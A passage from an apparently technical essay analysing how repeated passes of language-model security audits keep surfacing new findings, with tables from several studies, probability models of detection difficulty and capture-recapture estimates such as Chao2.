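| 1 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 103.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 126.6 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 145 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 16 |

A single round produced 44% of the unmatched findings, and the fifth round still added 10% of the total. A single round produced 88% to 97% of the matched findings that five rounds did, depending on how often the 24 less stable ones appeared. The passes therefore look almost saturated if the auditor counts matched findings, but far from saturated if the auditor counts unmatched ones.

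The configurations also differed widely:

| Configuration | Unmatched findings | In one pass only | In all five passes | Matched findings in all five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 36 | 17 | 6 | 26 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 60 | 37 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 54 | 25 | 5 | 29 of 36 |

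Opus 4.6 Medium produced no one-off findings, so its fifth pass added nothing on average. It had reached saturation by the usual test, but its average recall against the scanner's list was 68%, compared with about 81% for the two noisier Sonnet configurations. A model that reports few findings can stop producing new ones quickly and still miss many.

The clearest example is the largest project, where Opus 4.6 High got the same score in all five passes and missed every path traversal flaw on the scanner's list each time. Tal and colleagues observe that models tended to report a few examples of a repeated flaw without listing the rest. If a model stops at the same point in every pass, another pass will not find the rest.

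The summary scores don't show the variation here, just as the totals didn't on Pillow. Tal and colleagues score each configuration with F1, which combines recall with the share of reports that match the reference list. For Sonnet 4.6 Medium, F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, even though 37 of the configuration's 60 unmatched findings appeared just once. Each pass produced a similar number of unmatched findings, but the findings themselves were largely different.

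### How far to trust the stable group

Tal and colleagues write that true positives were usually stable, but their reference list comes from the company's own scanner, as they acknowledge, so it records what one product reports. The findings that did not match the list include false claims, minor review comments and real flaws that the scanner missed. Nobody checked every finding independently, so the study does not prove that real vulnerabilities recur and false ones do not.

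Matching by type alone also makes the stable group look more consistent than it is. If a project has two path traversal flaws and a model reports a different one in each pass, the scorer can credit the model for the same type both times. Tal and colleagues expect a stricter scorer to lower the agreement and expose more mistakes with repeated flaws.

The results are probably also stable partly because some flaws are easy to find. Every configuration found all the listed command injection, code injection and SQL injection flaws in every pass. For missing resource limits, which let an attacker exhaust a server, average recall ranged from 8% to 48%. A model can also read an entire program of a few hundred lines in each pass, so passes have little room to differ in what they examine. Tal and colleagues say their results don't cover large or multi-service applications. In a post about the benchmark,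 they propose a separate track with independent ground truth that outsiders can review.

### Three passes over web plugins

The plugin study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (June 2026), uses publicly documented vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed they could exploit, which avoids the problem of relying on a vendor's reference list. It covers four plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites, each with one such vulnerability. The plugins range from about 12,000 to about 350,000 lines of PHP code. Six models audited each plugin with five different prompts, and the researchers ran the whole experiment three times. Each model therefore had three chances to find the known flaw for each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt.

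| Model | Known flaw found in iterations 1, 2 and 3 (out of 20) | Same result in all three iterations (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10, 10, 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 9, 10, 9 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11, 14, 13 | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10, 7, 12 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7, 7, 7 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7, 6, 9 | 10 |

Qwen 3.5 found the flaw exactly seven times in each iteration, a detection rate of 35%, but its result changed between iterations for half of the combinations. It would look like the most consistent of the six models in a benchmark that published only detection rates.

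Gemini gave the same answer on every pass in 19 of the 20 combinations in this table, but in ten of those it missed the flaw every time. Claude was less consistent but benefited more from repetition. Judging by its counts, it found the flaw at least once in 15 of the 20 combinations, compared with an average of 12.7 per pass. The other five combinations all involve the fourth plugin, which has a cross-site scripting flaw (a way to plant hostile script in a web page) that no model found in 90 attempts. The models that examined the relevant code wrongly concluded that it was safe. Claude therefore seems to have found everything it could in three passes, and it would probably keep missing the fourth plugin's flaw in further passes.

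The researchers' comparison of the less consistent models to a coin flip fits only the two Qwen models. Excluding the plugin that no model solved, each Qwen model gave the same result in all three runs for 5 of 15 combinations, not much more than the quarter expected from fair coin flips. Claude and MiniMax each did so for 10 of 15, Codex for 12 and Gemini for 14.

The study has two weaknesses as a measure of saturation. It tracks only one known flaw per plugin, and the researchers could not check the rest of the more than 1,600 findings the models produced. The passes also may not have been identical, because subscription limits spread the work over several weeks, during which a provider could have changed its service.

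### The studies on one scale

A simple way to compare the studies is to ask how much of the combined findings a single pass recovers. If *U*(*k*) is the expected union after *k* passes, the share is

$$R(k)=\frac{U(1)}{U(k)}$$

The share of findings that one pass recovers depends on how many passes the researchers made. On Pillow, one pass recovers 81% of what two passes find, 65% of what five find and 55% of what ten find. The lowest possible share falls from 50% with two passes to 20% with five and 10% with ten. Comparing Pillow's 55% with a figure from a two-pass study would therefore make the Pillow results look much less stable than they were.

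The firmware study by MacDonald and colleagues can join the comparison too. Each of its five passes with Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with about nine findings. Of the 25 distinct issues, 16 appeared in one pass, five in two, one in three or four, and three in all five. For the Conduit gateway, Galea Curmi and Wilde published the two-pass share directly. The other values in this table follow from the published counts:

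| Target | What counts as a finding | One pass as a share of two | One pass as a share of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small JavaScript projects, matched | same type of flaw as on the scanner's list | 95–97% | 88–97% |
| Pillow | flagged location, not tested at runtime | 81% | 65% |
| Web plugins | known flaw, for each plugin and prompt | 68–97%, depending on the model | – |
| Conduit | confirmed security flaw, by root cause | 68–91%, depending on the model | – |
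| Small JavaScript projects, unmatched | same type, file and line | 69% | 44% |
| Root-of-trust firmware | nearby lines in the same file, after review | about 64% | about 36% |

In all of these studies, a second pass produces substantially different findings from the first, but the two overlap much more than independent passes would. The studies differ more from each other over five passes. The first three passes produce 88% of the distinct findings from all five on Pillow, 79% for the unmatched JavaScript findings and 72% on the firmware.

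Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, reports a similar figure: a single run of an early version of its auditing system found only about half of the bugs that multiple runs did. That figure can't go in the table because the number of runs is missing. It would be remarkably low for two runs, since they would have no bugs in common. It would be ordinary from about three, because one firmware pass also finds about half of what three find.

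### Why the curves are not interchangeable

An auditor can't apply the Pillow curve to another audit, even one with the same number of passes. The table puts the percentages on a common scale, but they come from passes that had different tasks.

One difference between the experiments is the number of uncertain judgments a finding must pass. In the Pillow experiment, a candidate faced only one. In MacDonald and colleagues' harness, the auditor has to report a flaw and two reviews then have to accept it. If a flaw had an 80% chance of surviving each of three such stages, it would appear in only about half of the passes (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Adding checks can therefore make a system's reports more accurate but less repeatable. This may partly explain why the firmware passes overlap so little, even though the maintainers accepted every finding they labelled from that configuration.

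The results also depend on what a study counts. The plugin study fixed its four targets in advance, so its table leaves out any other finding, however often the models produced it. Its results show how reliably a model finds a particular flaw, but not how long it would go on finding others. On Pillow, any of the 8,115 candidates could add to the union, even through a false verdict.

The matching rules differ too, and more findings count as new under a stricter rule. MacDonald and colleagues treated findings within ten lines of each other as the same, which can merge two flaws in one function or count one flaw twice if the model reports it at distant lines. The low share they report could change a fair amount under another rule.

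A short pilot on the actual code is probably a better guide for planning an audit than any of these curves. Two passes are enough to estimate *R*(2), and the table shows roughly what range to expect. But two passes can't show how long later ones will keep producing new findings. The unmatched JavaScript findings and the firmware differ by only about five points after two passes, but by eight points after five.

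### One-off findings can be real

A rising curve would matter much less if most findings that appear only once were false. The firmware study provides a rare check, because the maintainers accepted all 24 findings from its first three passes with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Automatic matching grouped these into 16 distinct issues.

Three issues appeared in all five passes, including these three, so they account for nine of the 24 findings. That leaves at most 15 findings for the other 13 issues, so at most two of those issues came up more than once. At least 11 of the 16 issues therefore came from only one pass, and the maintainers accepted them all. Some may be duplicates that the matching missed, but an auditor who discarded every one-off finding would have lost most of the real results.

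Cloudflare also found that the bugs a single run caught tended to be simpler and less subtle, which suggests that harder bugs are more likely to turn up in only some runs.

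## Why do new findings keep appearing after many passes?

New findings keep appearing mainly because some flaws are much harder to detect than others. The first passes find most of the easy ones, and the hard ones turn up a few at a time. This difference in difficulty alone can produce a long tail of new findings, even if every pass is independent and each flaw's detection probability stays the same.

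### How unequal chances slow an audit down

If a flaw has detection probability *p*, pass *m* is the first to find it when the *m* − 1 earlier passes all miss it and this one does not. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1). Adding up these chances over all *N* flaws gives the expected number of flaws that pass *m* finds first:

$$G(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}$$

Take two invented programs with 100 flaws each. In the first, every flaw has a detection probability of 0.5. In the second, 50 flaws have a probability of 0.9 and the other 50 a probability of 0.1. The first pass finds 50 flaws on average in either program, but after that the two audits go differently:

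| Passes | All at 0.5: union | Gain from the last pass | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1: union | Gain from the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 59 | 9 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 70.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0001 | 93.9 | 0.7 |

After two passes, 41 flaws remain undiscovered in the mixed program, compared with 25 in the uniform program. The mixed program nevertheless looks closer to saturation because its gain dropped from 50 to 9. The first pass found nearly all the easy flaws, leaving five easy ones and 45 hard ones. The average detection probability of the remaining flaws therefore fell from 0.5 to 0.18, and then to 0.11 after the second pass. In the uniform program, the remaining flaws stay as easy to find as the first ones.

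Whenever some flaws are easier to detect than others, two or more passes are expected to find fewer distinct flaws in total than they would if every flaw had the average detection probability.

The Pillow curve shows this slowdown. The first pass found 134 locations and the second added 32. If all locations had been equally easy to find, each gain would have been the same fraction of the one before, so the third pass would have added about eight locations and the tenth almost none. They actually added 18 and 5.5.

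### From an exponential to a power law

Real flaws don't fall neatly into two groups. A common way to describe a continuous spread is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. A small *a* puts many flaws near probability 0, and a small *b* puts many near 1. The average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If detection probabilities follow this distribution, the expected share of flaws that escape *m* passes is

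$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^m\right]=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,m^{-a}$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next pass also misses a flaw that *j* passes have already missed. This chance approaches 1 as *j* grows, because a flaw that many passes have missed is probably hard to find. The approximation on the right holds for large *m*. Its first part is a constant (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions), so the undiscovered share falls as a power of the number of passes.

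If *a* and *b* are both 1, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the undiscovered share after *m* passes is 1/(*m* + 1). That is 9.1% after ten passes and 4.8% after twenty, so doubling the number of passes roughly halves the undiscovered share. If every flaw instead had a probability of 0.5, the second ten passes would cut that share by a factor of 1,024. As *a* shrinks, extra passes find a smaller fraction of the remaining flaws. At *a* = 0.5, doubling the passes finds only about 29% of them.

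This result also holds for some distributions other than the beta. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when language models attempt benchmark problems many times, the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems falls as a power law if and only if the distribution of success probabilities follows a power law close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a shorter derivation in one direction, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) works out the beta case. For audits, the long-run shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on how many flaws have a detection probability close to zero, and the first few passes reveal little about those flaws.

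*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted beta distributions to the results of 16 models repeatedly writing code for 99 problems. Both parameters were well below 1, so the models tended to solve a given problem either nearly always or nearly never. Writing code is a different task from auditing it, but findings in the audit studies follow a similar pattern, with many appearing in every pass and many others in only one.

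### Rare flaws and impossible ones

An auditor who repeats the audit will eventually find a flaw with a low detection probability per pass (*p*), but not one with *p* = 0. The auditor needs 69 passes for an even chance of finding a flaw with *p* = 0.01, and 693 for one with *p* = 0.001.

Results alone can't separate these cases. A flaw with a detection probability of 0.26, which is not even especially rare, still escapes ten passes 5% of the time. (The next section covers Chao2 and other estimates of how many findings the passes have missed.)

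*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows, using a safety benchmark, that a short test can miss many risky prompts. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 prompts in five attempts each. In a separate test with 150 attempts per prompt, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 790 of them (16%). The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, even though the short test had found only half of the risky prompts. Similarly, a steady number of findings per pass doesn't show how many flaws an audit has missed. Even 150 attempts don't prove that the remaining prompts are safe, since a prompt with a 2% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no unsafe answers.

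Knowing how the harness works can sometimes show that a flaw has no chance of being found. The known Pillow vulnerabilities that never reached the model had a detection probability of exactly zero in that setup. If the model examines a flaw and judges it safe every time, it is harder to tell whether the probability is zero, because the next pass might report it.

### Evidence from repeated security audits

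The unmatched findings that Tal and colleagues counted in small JavaScript projects are consistent with some findings being more likely to be detected than others. The 161 findings appeared in an average of 2.2 of five passes. If they all had the same detection probability, about 43 would have appeared once and about two in all five passes, but 80 appeared once and 22 in all five. Pooling the five configurations could explain some of that spread, but Sonnet 4.6 Medium shows the same pattern alone. Of its 60 findings, 37 appeared once and five appeared in every pass. With equal probabilities, a set with that many findings that appeared only once would almost never include five that appeared in every pass.

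*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question on 95 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) in eight production software projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, and AISLE's own systems had found all 95. Ten small or inexpensive models looked for each vulnerability in four passes with a generated briefing about the code and four without. Each model received the files that contained the flaw, and a separate model then checked whether any finding matched the flaw's location, cause, attack condition and impact.

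Four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one pass did. Of the combinations of model, vulnerability and briefing condition that succeeded at least once, 62% succeeded in only one, two or three of the four passes, and 38% succeeded in all four. Based on the average success rate, only about a fifth would have succeeded in all four if they had all shared the same detection probability.

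With the briefing, every model found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and no model found 11 others in 40 passes. One of those 11 was found without the briefing, so 40 failures with one version of a harness did not mean the models could not find it. All 80 passes missed the other ten. Nine of the 11 were in C code, where Simecek and colleagues suggest the evidence often lies outside the files the model received.

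This benchmark probably makes repeated passes look more effective than they would in an ordinary audit. An AI system had already found every flaw in it, so it contains few flaws that current models can't find. The models also didn't have to choose which files to read.

### When independent passes are too optimistic

Simecek and colleagues also tried to predict detection from two numbers, the strength of the scanner and the difficulty of the vulnerability. In their formula, the difference between the two sets the log-odds of detection, and from that comes an expected probability *p* for each scanner and vulnerability. They then compared two accounts of the passes:

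- In the *binomial* version, every pass is an independent coin flip with probability *p*.
- In the *beta-binomial* version, each combination of scanner and vulnerability first draws its own probability from a beta distribution with average *p*. All four passes then use that probability.

The parameters of the beta distribution are κ*p* and κ(1 − *p*), which sum to κ. A very large κ keeps the drawn probabilities close to *p*, so the results nearly match those of the binomial version. A small κ spreads the probabilities out, so passes on the same flaw agree more often than independent coin flips with probability *p* would. (One sentence in the paper describes a small κ as meaning less agreement, which contradicts the formula.) The correlation between two passes is 1/(κ + 1).

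The beta-binomial version predicted left-out results much better, by 155 points on a log scale with a standard error of 21. Simecek and colleagues conclude that repeated passes are more correlated than the binomial version allows. However, the passes may still be independent. A model may be good at some kinds of flaw and poor at others, which gives it a fixed detection probability for each flaw that a single strength score can't capture. Both explanations produce the same counts, so the fit can't show which is correct.

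*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, an earlier study by the same group (Buran and Čadek), used κ in the same way for a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of agent tasks. The beta-binomial version also fitted much better there. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper from AISLE at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports κ ≈ 6.8 for audits, based on ten runs of each of 50 models on each of 50 public vulnerabilities. If κ is again the sum of the two beta parameters, as the related papers suggest, the correlation between two passes over the same flaw is about 0.13.

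That sounds small, and after two passes it hardly matters. A flaw with an average detection probability of 0.5 escapes both 28% of the time, compared with 25% under independence at exactly 0.5. The gap widens with more passes:

$$\prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{3.4+j}{6.8+j}\approx 0.018 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

All ten passes miss the flaw about 1.8% of the time, nearly 20 times as often as if each pass were an independent coin flip. The calculation uses only the average probability, so it holds whatever explains the correlation.

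The value of 6.8 may not carry over to other audits, because the researchers chose only vulnerabilities that models found in some runs and missed in others. They also set a target of at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the 50. The model with the highest expected count from a single pass, 26.7, needed $41 of repeated scanning to reach the target, while a portfolio of cheap models needed less than $1.

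The portfolio was both cheaper per pass and more varied, so the ratio of 41 to 1 doesn't isolate the value of variety. The advantage was much smaller when HoF-Bench compared equal numbers of passes. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, and four passes with the strongest model found 65. In another comparison, 12 passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the four passes with the strongest model cost $128.

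### PROBE: ten passes over a million lines of code

The most detailed data on long tails come from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company LogicStar.ai and ETH Zurich. It covers bugs in general, and few of them concern security. For example, missing or weak credential checks make up only about 0.3% of what the models reported. The findings include false positives, so the curves below show reported bugs, only some of which are real.

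The benchmark consists of 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, with about 1.1 million lines of code, as they stood on 1 January 2025. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs in that code that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A single agent session asked to audit a whole project found less than 1% of these. The researchers therefore split the files into 740 fixed groups and gave each group its own session, with a briefing, extracts from related code and access to the rest of the project. Here, one pass means all 740 sessions.

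They made five passes with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and ten with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. As on Pillow, the totals varied little between passes, but the findings themselves differed. Muse Spark found an average of 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs and Luna 7.6%, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point or slightly more. Two Muse Spark passes shared only 63% of their findings, and two Luna passes shared 57%.

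A filter first compared every pair of findings by location, wording and code, and dropped the pairs that had little in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then applied the one-fix rule to the remaining pairs, and any findings linked by a chain of matches became one. Merging reduced Luna's 27,737 findings to 7,472. Judging the 180,287 remaining pairs cost $1,007, compared with roughly $150 for the ten passes themselves.

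Unlike the security studies discussed earlier, PROBE tests its matching of written findings against expert labels. On a sample with 67 true matches, precision averaged 98.8% and recall 97.6%. These figures apply to individual pairs of general bugs. The error rate for whole groups could be higher, because one wrong link can join two groups. Missed matches could account for some of the apparent new findings, but probably not most of them. Luna passes six to ten each added 357 findings on average. If the model missed 2.4% of duplicates, about 55 of those findings would be duplicates counted as new.

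### A supply of findings with no fixed size

Paina and colleagues describe these results with a *stable-beta process*. It works like this:

1. Every possible finding has its own fixed probability of appearing in a pass, and passes are independent.
2. The process sets no total number of findings. It states how many to expect at each level of probability, with more and more of them as the probability approaches zero.
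3. The full list is therefore infinite, but most of it is so rare that any one pass contains a finite number.
4. These expectations determine how many findings should appear in exactly one pass, exactly two, and so on. Fitting the process means choosing its parameters so that these numbers match the observed ones.

The expected number of findings near probability *p* is proportional to

$$p^{-1-\sigma}(1-p)^{c+\sigma-1}$$

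This is the formula for a beta distribution with *a* = −σ. An ordinary beta distribution needs a positive *a* to keep the total finite, but this process allows an infinite total. A third parameter, α, is the average number of findings per pass. The parameter *c* affects how much two passes overlap, and σ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how fast rare findings accumulate. When σ is above zero, the expected number of distinct findings grows without limit, eventually in proportion to the number of passes raised to the power σ.

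The researchers compared this process with two alternatives that have a finite pool of findings. The table gives the chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed counts:

| Assumption | Muse Spark 1.3, 5 passes | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool, one shared probability | 22,197 | about 1.7 million |
| Finite pool, beta-distributed probabilities | 318 | 402 |
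| Stable-beta process | 2.1 | 13.3 |

Only the stable-beta process passed the statistical test, though narrowly for Luna (p = 0.064). The test assumes that findings are independent of each other, and the correlated verdicts within Pillow batches give reason to doubt that. Still, the differences are probably too large for this to explain. In the finite beta version, the fitted value of *a* was also 0.01, the lowest the researchers allowed, which suggests that the data contain more rare findings than that version can describe.

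For Luna, the fitted values are α = 2,644, *c* = 0.254 and σ = 0.287. The expected gain from pass *m* follows from them:

$$G(m)=\alpha\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{c+\sigma+j-1}{c+j}$$

| Luna passes | Expected union | Gain from the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,644 | 2,644 |
| 2 | 3,785 | 1,141 |
| 5 | 5,680 | 507 |
| 10 | 7,470 | 295 |
| 20 | 9,650 | 176 |
| 100 | 16,700 | 55 |

The first four rows agree closely with the data, as expected, since the parameters come from the same ten passes. The last two rows are extrapolations. If they hold, 90 more passes would slightly more than double the list, and the hundredth pass would still add 55 findings.

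### Are the late findings real?

A fixed version of a program contains a finite number of bugs, so if the union of findings grew forever, most of them would eventually be false. With *U* real bugs and *K* distinct findings, the false share is at least 1 − *U*/*K*. For example, if the 20 projects contained 10,000 real bugs, at least 40% of the 16,700 findings after 100 passes would be false. Nobody knows *U*, so Paina and colleagues can't calculate this minimum.

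Ten passes also can't show that the supply of findings is infinite. A finite pool with enough very rare findings would produce nearly the same counts over those ten passes, and the curve would bend only in later ones. The good fit is strong evidence of a long tail of rare findings, but much weaker evidence of where that tail ends.

To check whether findings were valid, the researchers sampled 100 from one pass of each of nine configurations and asked a panel of models to reproduce each bug with a proof of concept. Excluding undecided cases, the panel confirmed 89% of Luna's findings and 71% of Muse Spark's. The panel may have been somewhat lenient, because a human grader rejected nine findings that it had confirmed and confirmed none that it had rejected.

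Those percentages are weak evidence about the tail, because each sample came from a single pass. According to the fitted process, one-off findings make up about 39% of Luna's combined list but only about 11% of any one pass. The panel rejected about 11% of the Luna findings it decided on. That result is consistent with every one-off finding being false, but also with the one-offs being as reliable as the rest. A sample of only one-off findings would help settle this.

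Together, the five Muse Spark passes found 26.7% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, about 1.7 times the average for one pass, and roughly twice as many distinct findings as one pass. This is some indirect evidence that later passes were still finding bugs that mattered to maintainers, at a somewhat lower rate. Findings that recurred were more likely to match a fix. For Luna, 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten passes matched one, compared with 7.0% of the findings in an average pass.

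## Can the overlap between passes show how many bugs remain?

The overlap between passes can show that an audit setup has more to report and give a rough minimum for how much more, but it can't show how many bugs remain in the code. The estimate uses *capture-recapture*, a method from wildlife biology in which researchers catch animals, mark them, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch.

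### The two-sample estimate

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62, and six of them have bands. If the frogs have mixed, the share of banded frogs in the second catch should match the share in the whole pond. So 6/62 should equal 41/*N*, which makes *N* about 424. In general,

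$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\times n_2}{\text{overlap}}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples. In an audit, the first pass does the marking and the second does the recapturing.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a table with one unknown cell. These are the counts for two average passes over Pillow, the image library that Wu and colleagues scanned ten times:

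| | Second pass reported it | Second pass missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First pass reported it | 102 | 32 |
| First pass missed it | 32 | ? |

If the passes are independent and all locations are equally easy to find, the second pass should have the same ratio of hits to misses in both rows. Then 102/32 = 32/?, and the unknown cell is about 10. The four cells add up to 176, the same as 134 × 134/102.

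The formula tends to be inaccurate with small samples, and it gives no estimate if the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. It lowers the frog estimate from 424 to 377 but changes the Pillow estimate by only about 0.1.

The Pillow estimate was far too low. Two passes had found 166 locations, so it implied that ten were left, yet the ten passes together found 243. The cause is unequal detection. If finding *i* has the same detection probability *pᵢ* in both passes, each pass reports Σ*pᵢ* findings on average and the expected overlap is Σ*pᵢ*². With many findings, the estimate then comes out near

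$$\frac{\left(\sum p_i\right)^2}{\sum p_i^2}=\frac{N}{1+\sigma^2/\bar p^{\,2}}$$

where *p̄* is the average detection probability and σ its standard deviation across findings. Any variation makes the result too small, because easy findings fill the overlap. In the previous section's invented program, half of the 100 flaws had a detection probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. Two passes find 59 of them on average, and the formula gives 61. An auditor would conclude that two flaws were left when there were 41.

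### From design reviews to vulnerabilities

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s. Mills planted artificial bugs in a program before testing it, then used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs the testers had missed. Basin compared two testers' lists instead of planting bugs. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to reviews of software designs. They didn't know the true number of faults, so they asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible.

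Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, simulated reviews in which some faults were harder to find than others and some reviewers were better than others. The standard estimator worked satisfactorily if they first sorted the faults into a few groups of similar difficulty, but it could perform poorly without the grouping.

Later researchers described four models. In the first, all faults are equally hard to find and all inspectors are equally good. In the others, faults differ in difficulty (*Mh*), inspectors differ in ability (*Mt*), or both differ (*Mth*). Geer's column swaps the labels *Mh* and *Mt*. *Mh* probably fits language-model audits better than human inspections, because repeated passes with a fixed setup do not differ in ability as human inspectors always do.

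The most useful accuracy test comes from Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects, each read by six to eight professionals at a NASA centre. By combining the readers into every possible team of two to six, they could compare hundreds of estimates with the truth:

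- Most estimates were too low.
- With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory. For teams of three, the jackknife (an estimator for the *Mh* model) was typically 27% too low.
- Chao's estimators, which the next part explains, were closer on average but sometimes wildly high. The worst estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.
- With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for unequal difficulty did best, and Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife.

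An inaccurate estimate of the remaining bugs can still support a sensible decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and judged the estimates only by whether they led to the right choice about inspecting again. Using Chapman's estimator led to better choices than the usual practice of never inspecting twice.

The method would probably work less well for a language-model audit than it did in these results. Briand and colleagues knew every defect in advance, so their counts included no false reports, and two people removed duplicates from the inspectors' lists.

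Marcel Böhme applies the idea to fuzzing, treating each generated input as an observation and each bug as a species. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, he uses the bugs seen exactly once to estimate the risk that the campaign has missed one, and so to decide when to stop. They also point out that a bug's rarity in such a campaign depends on the tool and can't be used to judge how often users will encounter it. The same must be true of language models, so a flaw that one model finds in one pass out of ten could be obvious to an attacker.

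In 2015, Geer proposed using capture-recapture to estimate the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, and knew of nobody who had done so. He wanted to know whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough that fixing one makes a difference, or so dense that it hardly matters. He suggested commissioning at least three independent penetration tests of the same target, or reviews by three firms that sell code analysis.

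Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies the two-sample formula to bugs found by a company's own engineers and by outside researchers. In its worked example, the engineers find 40 bugs and the outsiders find 20, with four in common. The post puts the total at 100 bugs, but its own formula gives 200, because the outsiders found four of the engineers' 40 bugs, which is 10%, not the 20% the post uses.

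Geer also described a *removal* method, in which the biologist keeps each catch and tracks how quickly the catches shrink. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post from the security company HackerOne, apply it to AI systems with the formula *n*₁²/(*n*₁ − *n*₂). In their hypothetical example, a first pass finds 800 flaws and a second finds 720 more, so the formula estimates 8,000 in all. They interpret this as showing a dense population of flaws. But the number of new findings could also barely fall because the model produces new false claims in every pass, or because the merging step misses duplicates.

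The removal formula adds no information for repeated passes over unchanged code. If each pass reports *n* findings, the second adds *n* minus the overlap, and the formula reduces to *n*²/overlap. On Pillow, 134²/(134 − 32) again gives 176.

### Chao2 and the findings nobody has seen

With more than two passes, an auditor can use the rare findings, which say the most about the missing ones. *Chao2*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, needs only the number of distinct findings *S*, the number of passes *m*, and the numbers seen in exactly one pass (Q1) and exactly two (Q2):

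$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}}=S+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

The invented table in the first section has four passes and six findings, with Q1 and Q2 both equal to 2, so the second term is 0.75 and the estimate is 6.75. When there are only two passes and both report the same number of findings, the formula gives the same result as the two-sample estimate.

The correction is a minimum, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. For any set of detection probabilities, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

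$$\left(\sum p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}\right)^2\le\;\sum(1-p_i)^m\;\times\;\sum p_i^2(1-p_i)^{m-2}$$

The first sum on the right is the expected number of findings that all *m* passes miss. The sum on the left is the expected value of Q1/*m*, and the last sum is the expected value of 2Q2/(*m*(*m* − 1)). Dividing both sides by the last sum gives Chao2's correction as a lower bound on the expected number missed. The two sides are equal only if all the findings that a pass can miss are equally hard to find.

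The minimum holds for the expected counts, but in a single audit Q2 can be low by chance and push the estimate far too high, which explains the outliers in the inspection study. If Q2 is zero, the usual substitute for Q1²/(2Q2) is Q1(Q1 − 1)/2, which adds no correction when there is only a single one-off finding. Żatuchin found this case in 12 of his 50 questions to the search-enabled model Sonar. For the typical question, the Chao2 estimate implied that the list of company names was complete, although 32 of the 50 lists contained a name that appeared only once.

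The formula also assumes a fixed, finite population, as *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) notes of the related formula Chao1. Without one, the number of findings can exceed the estimated total. The curve that Paina and colleagues fitted to their ten passes with GPT-5.6 Luna implies about 2,950 findings seen in only one pass and 1,110 seen in two, which gives a Chao2 total of about 11,000. The same curve reaches that total after about 30 passes and keeps rising.

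### What will the next pass add?

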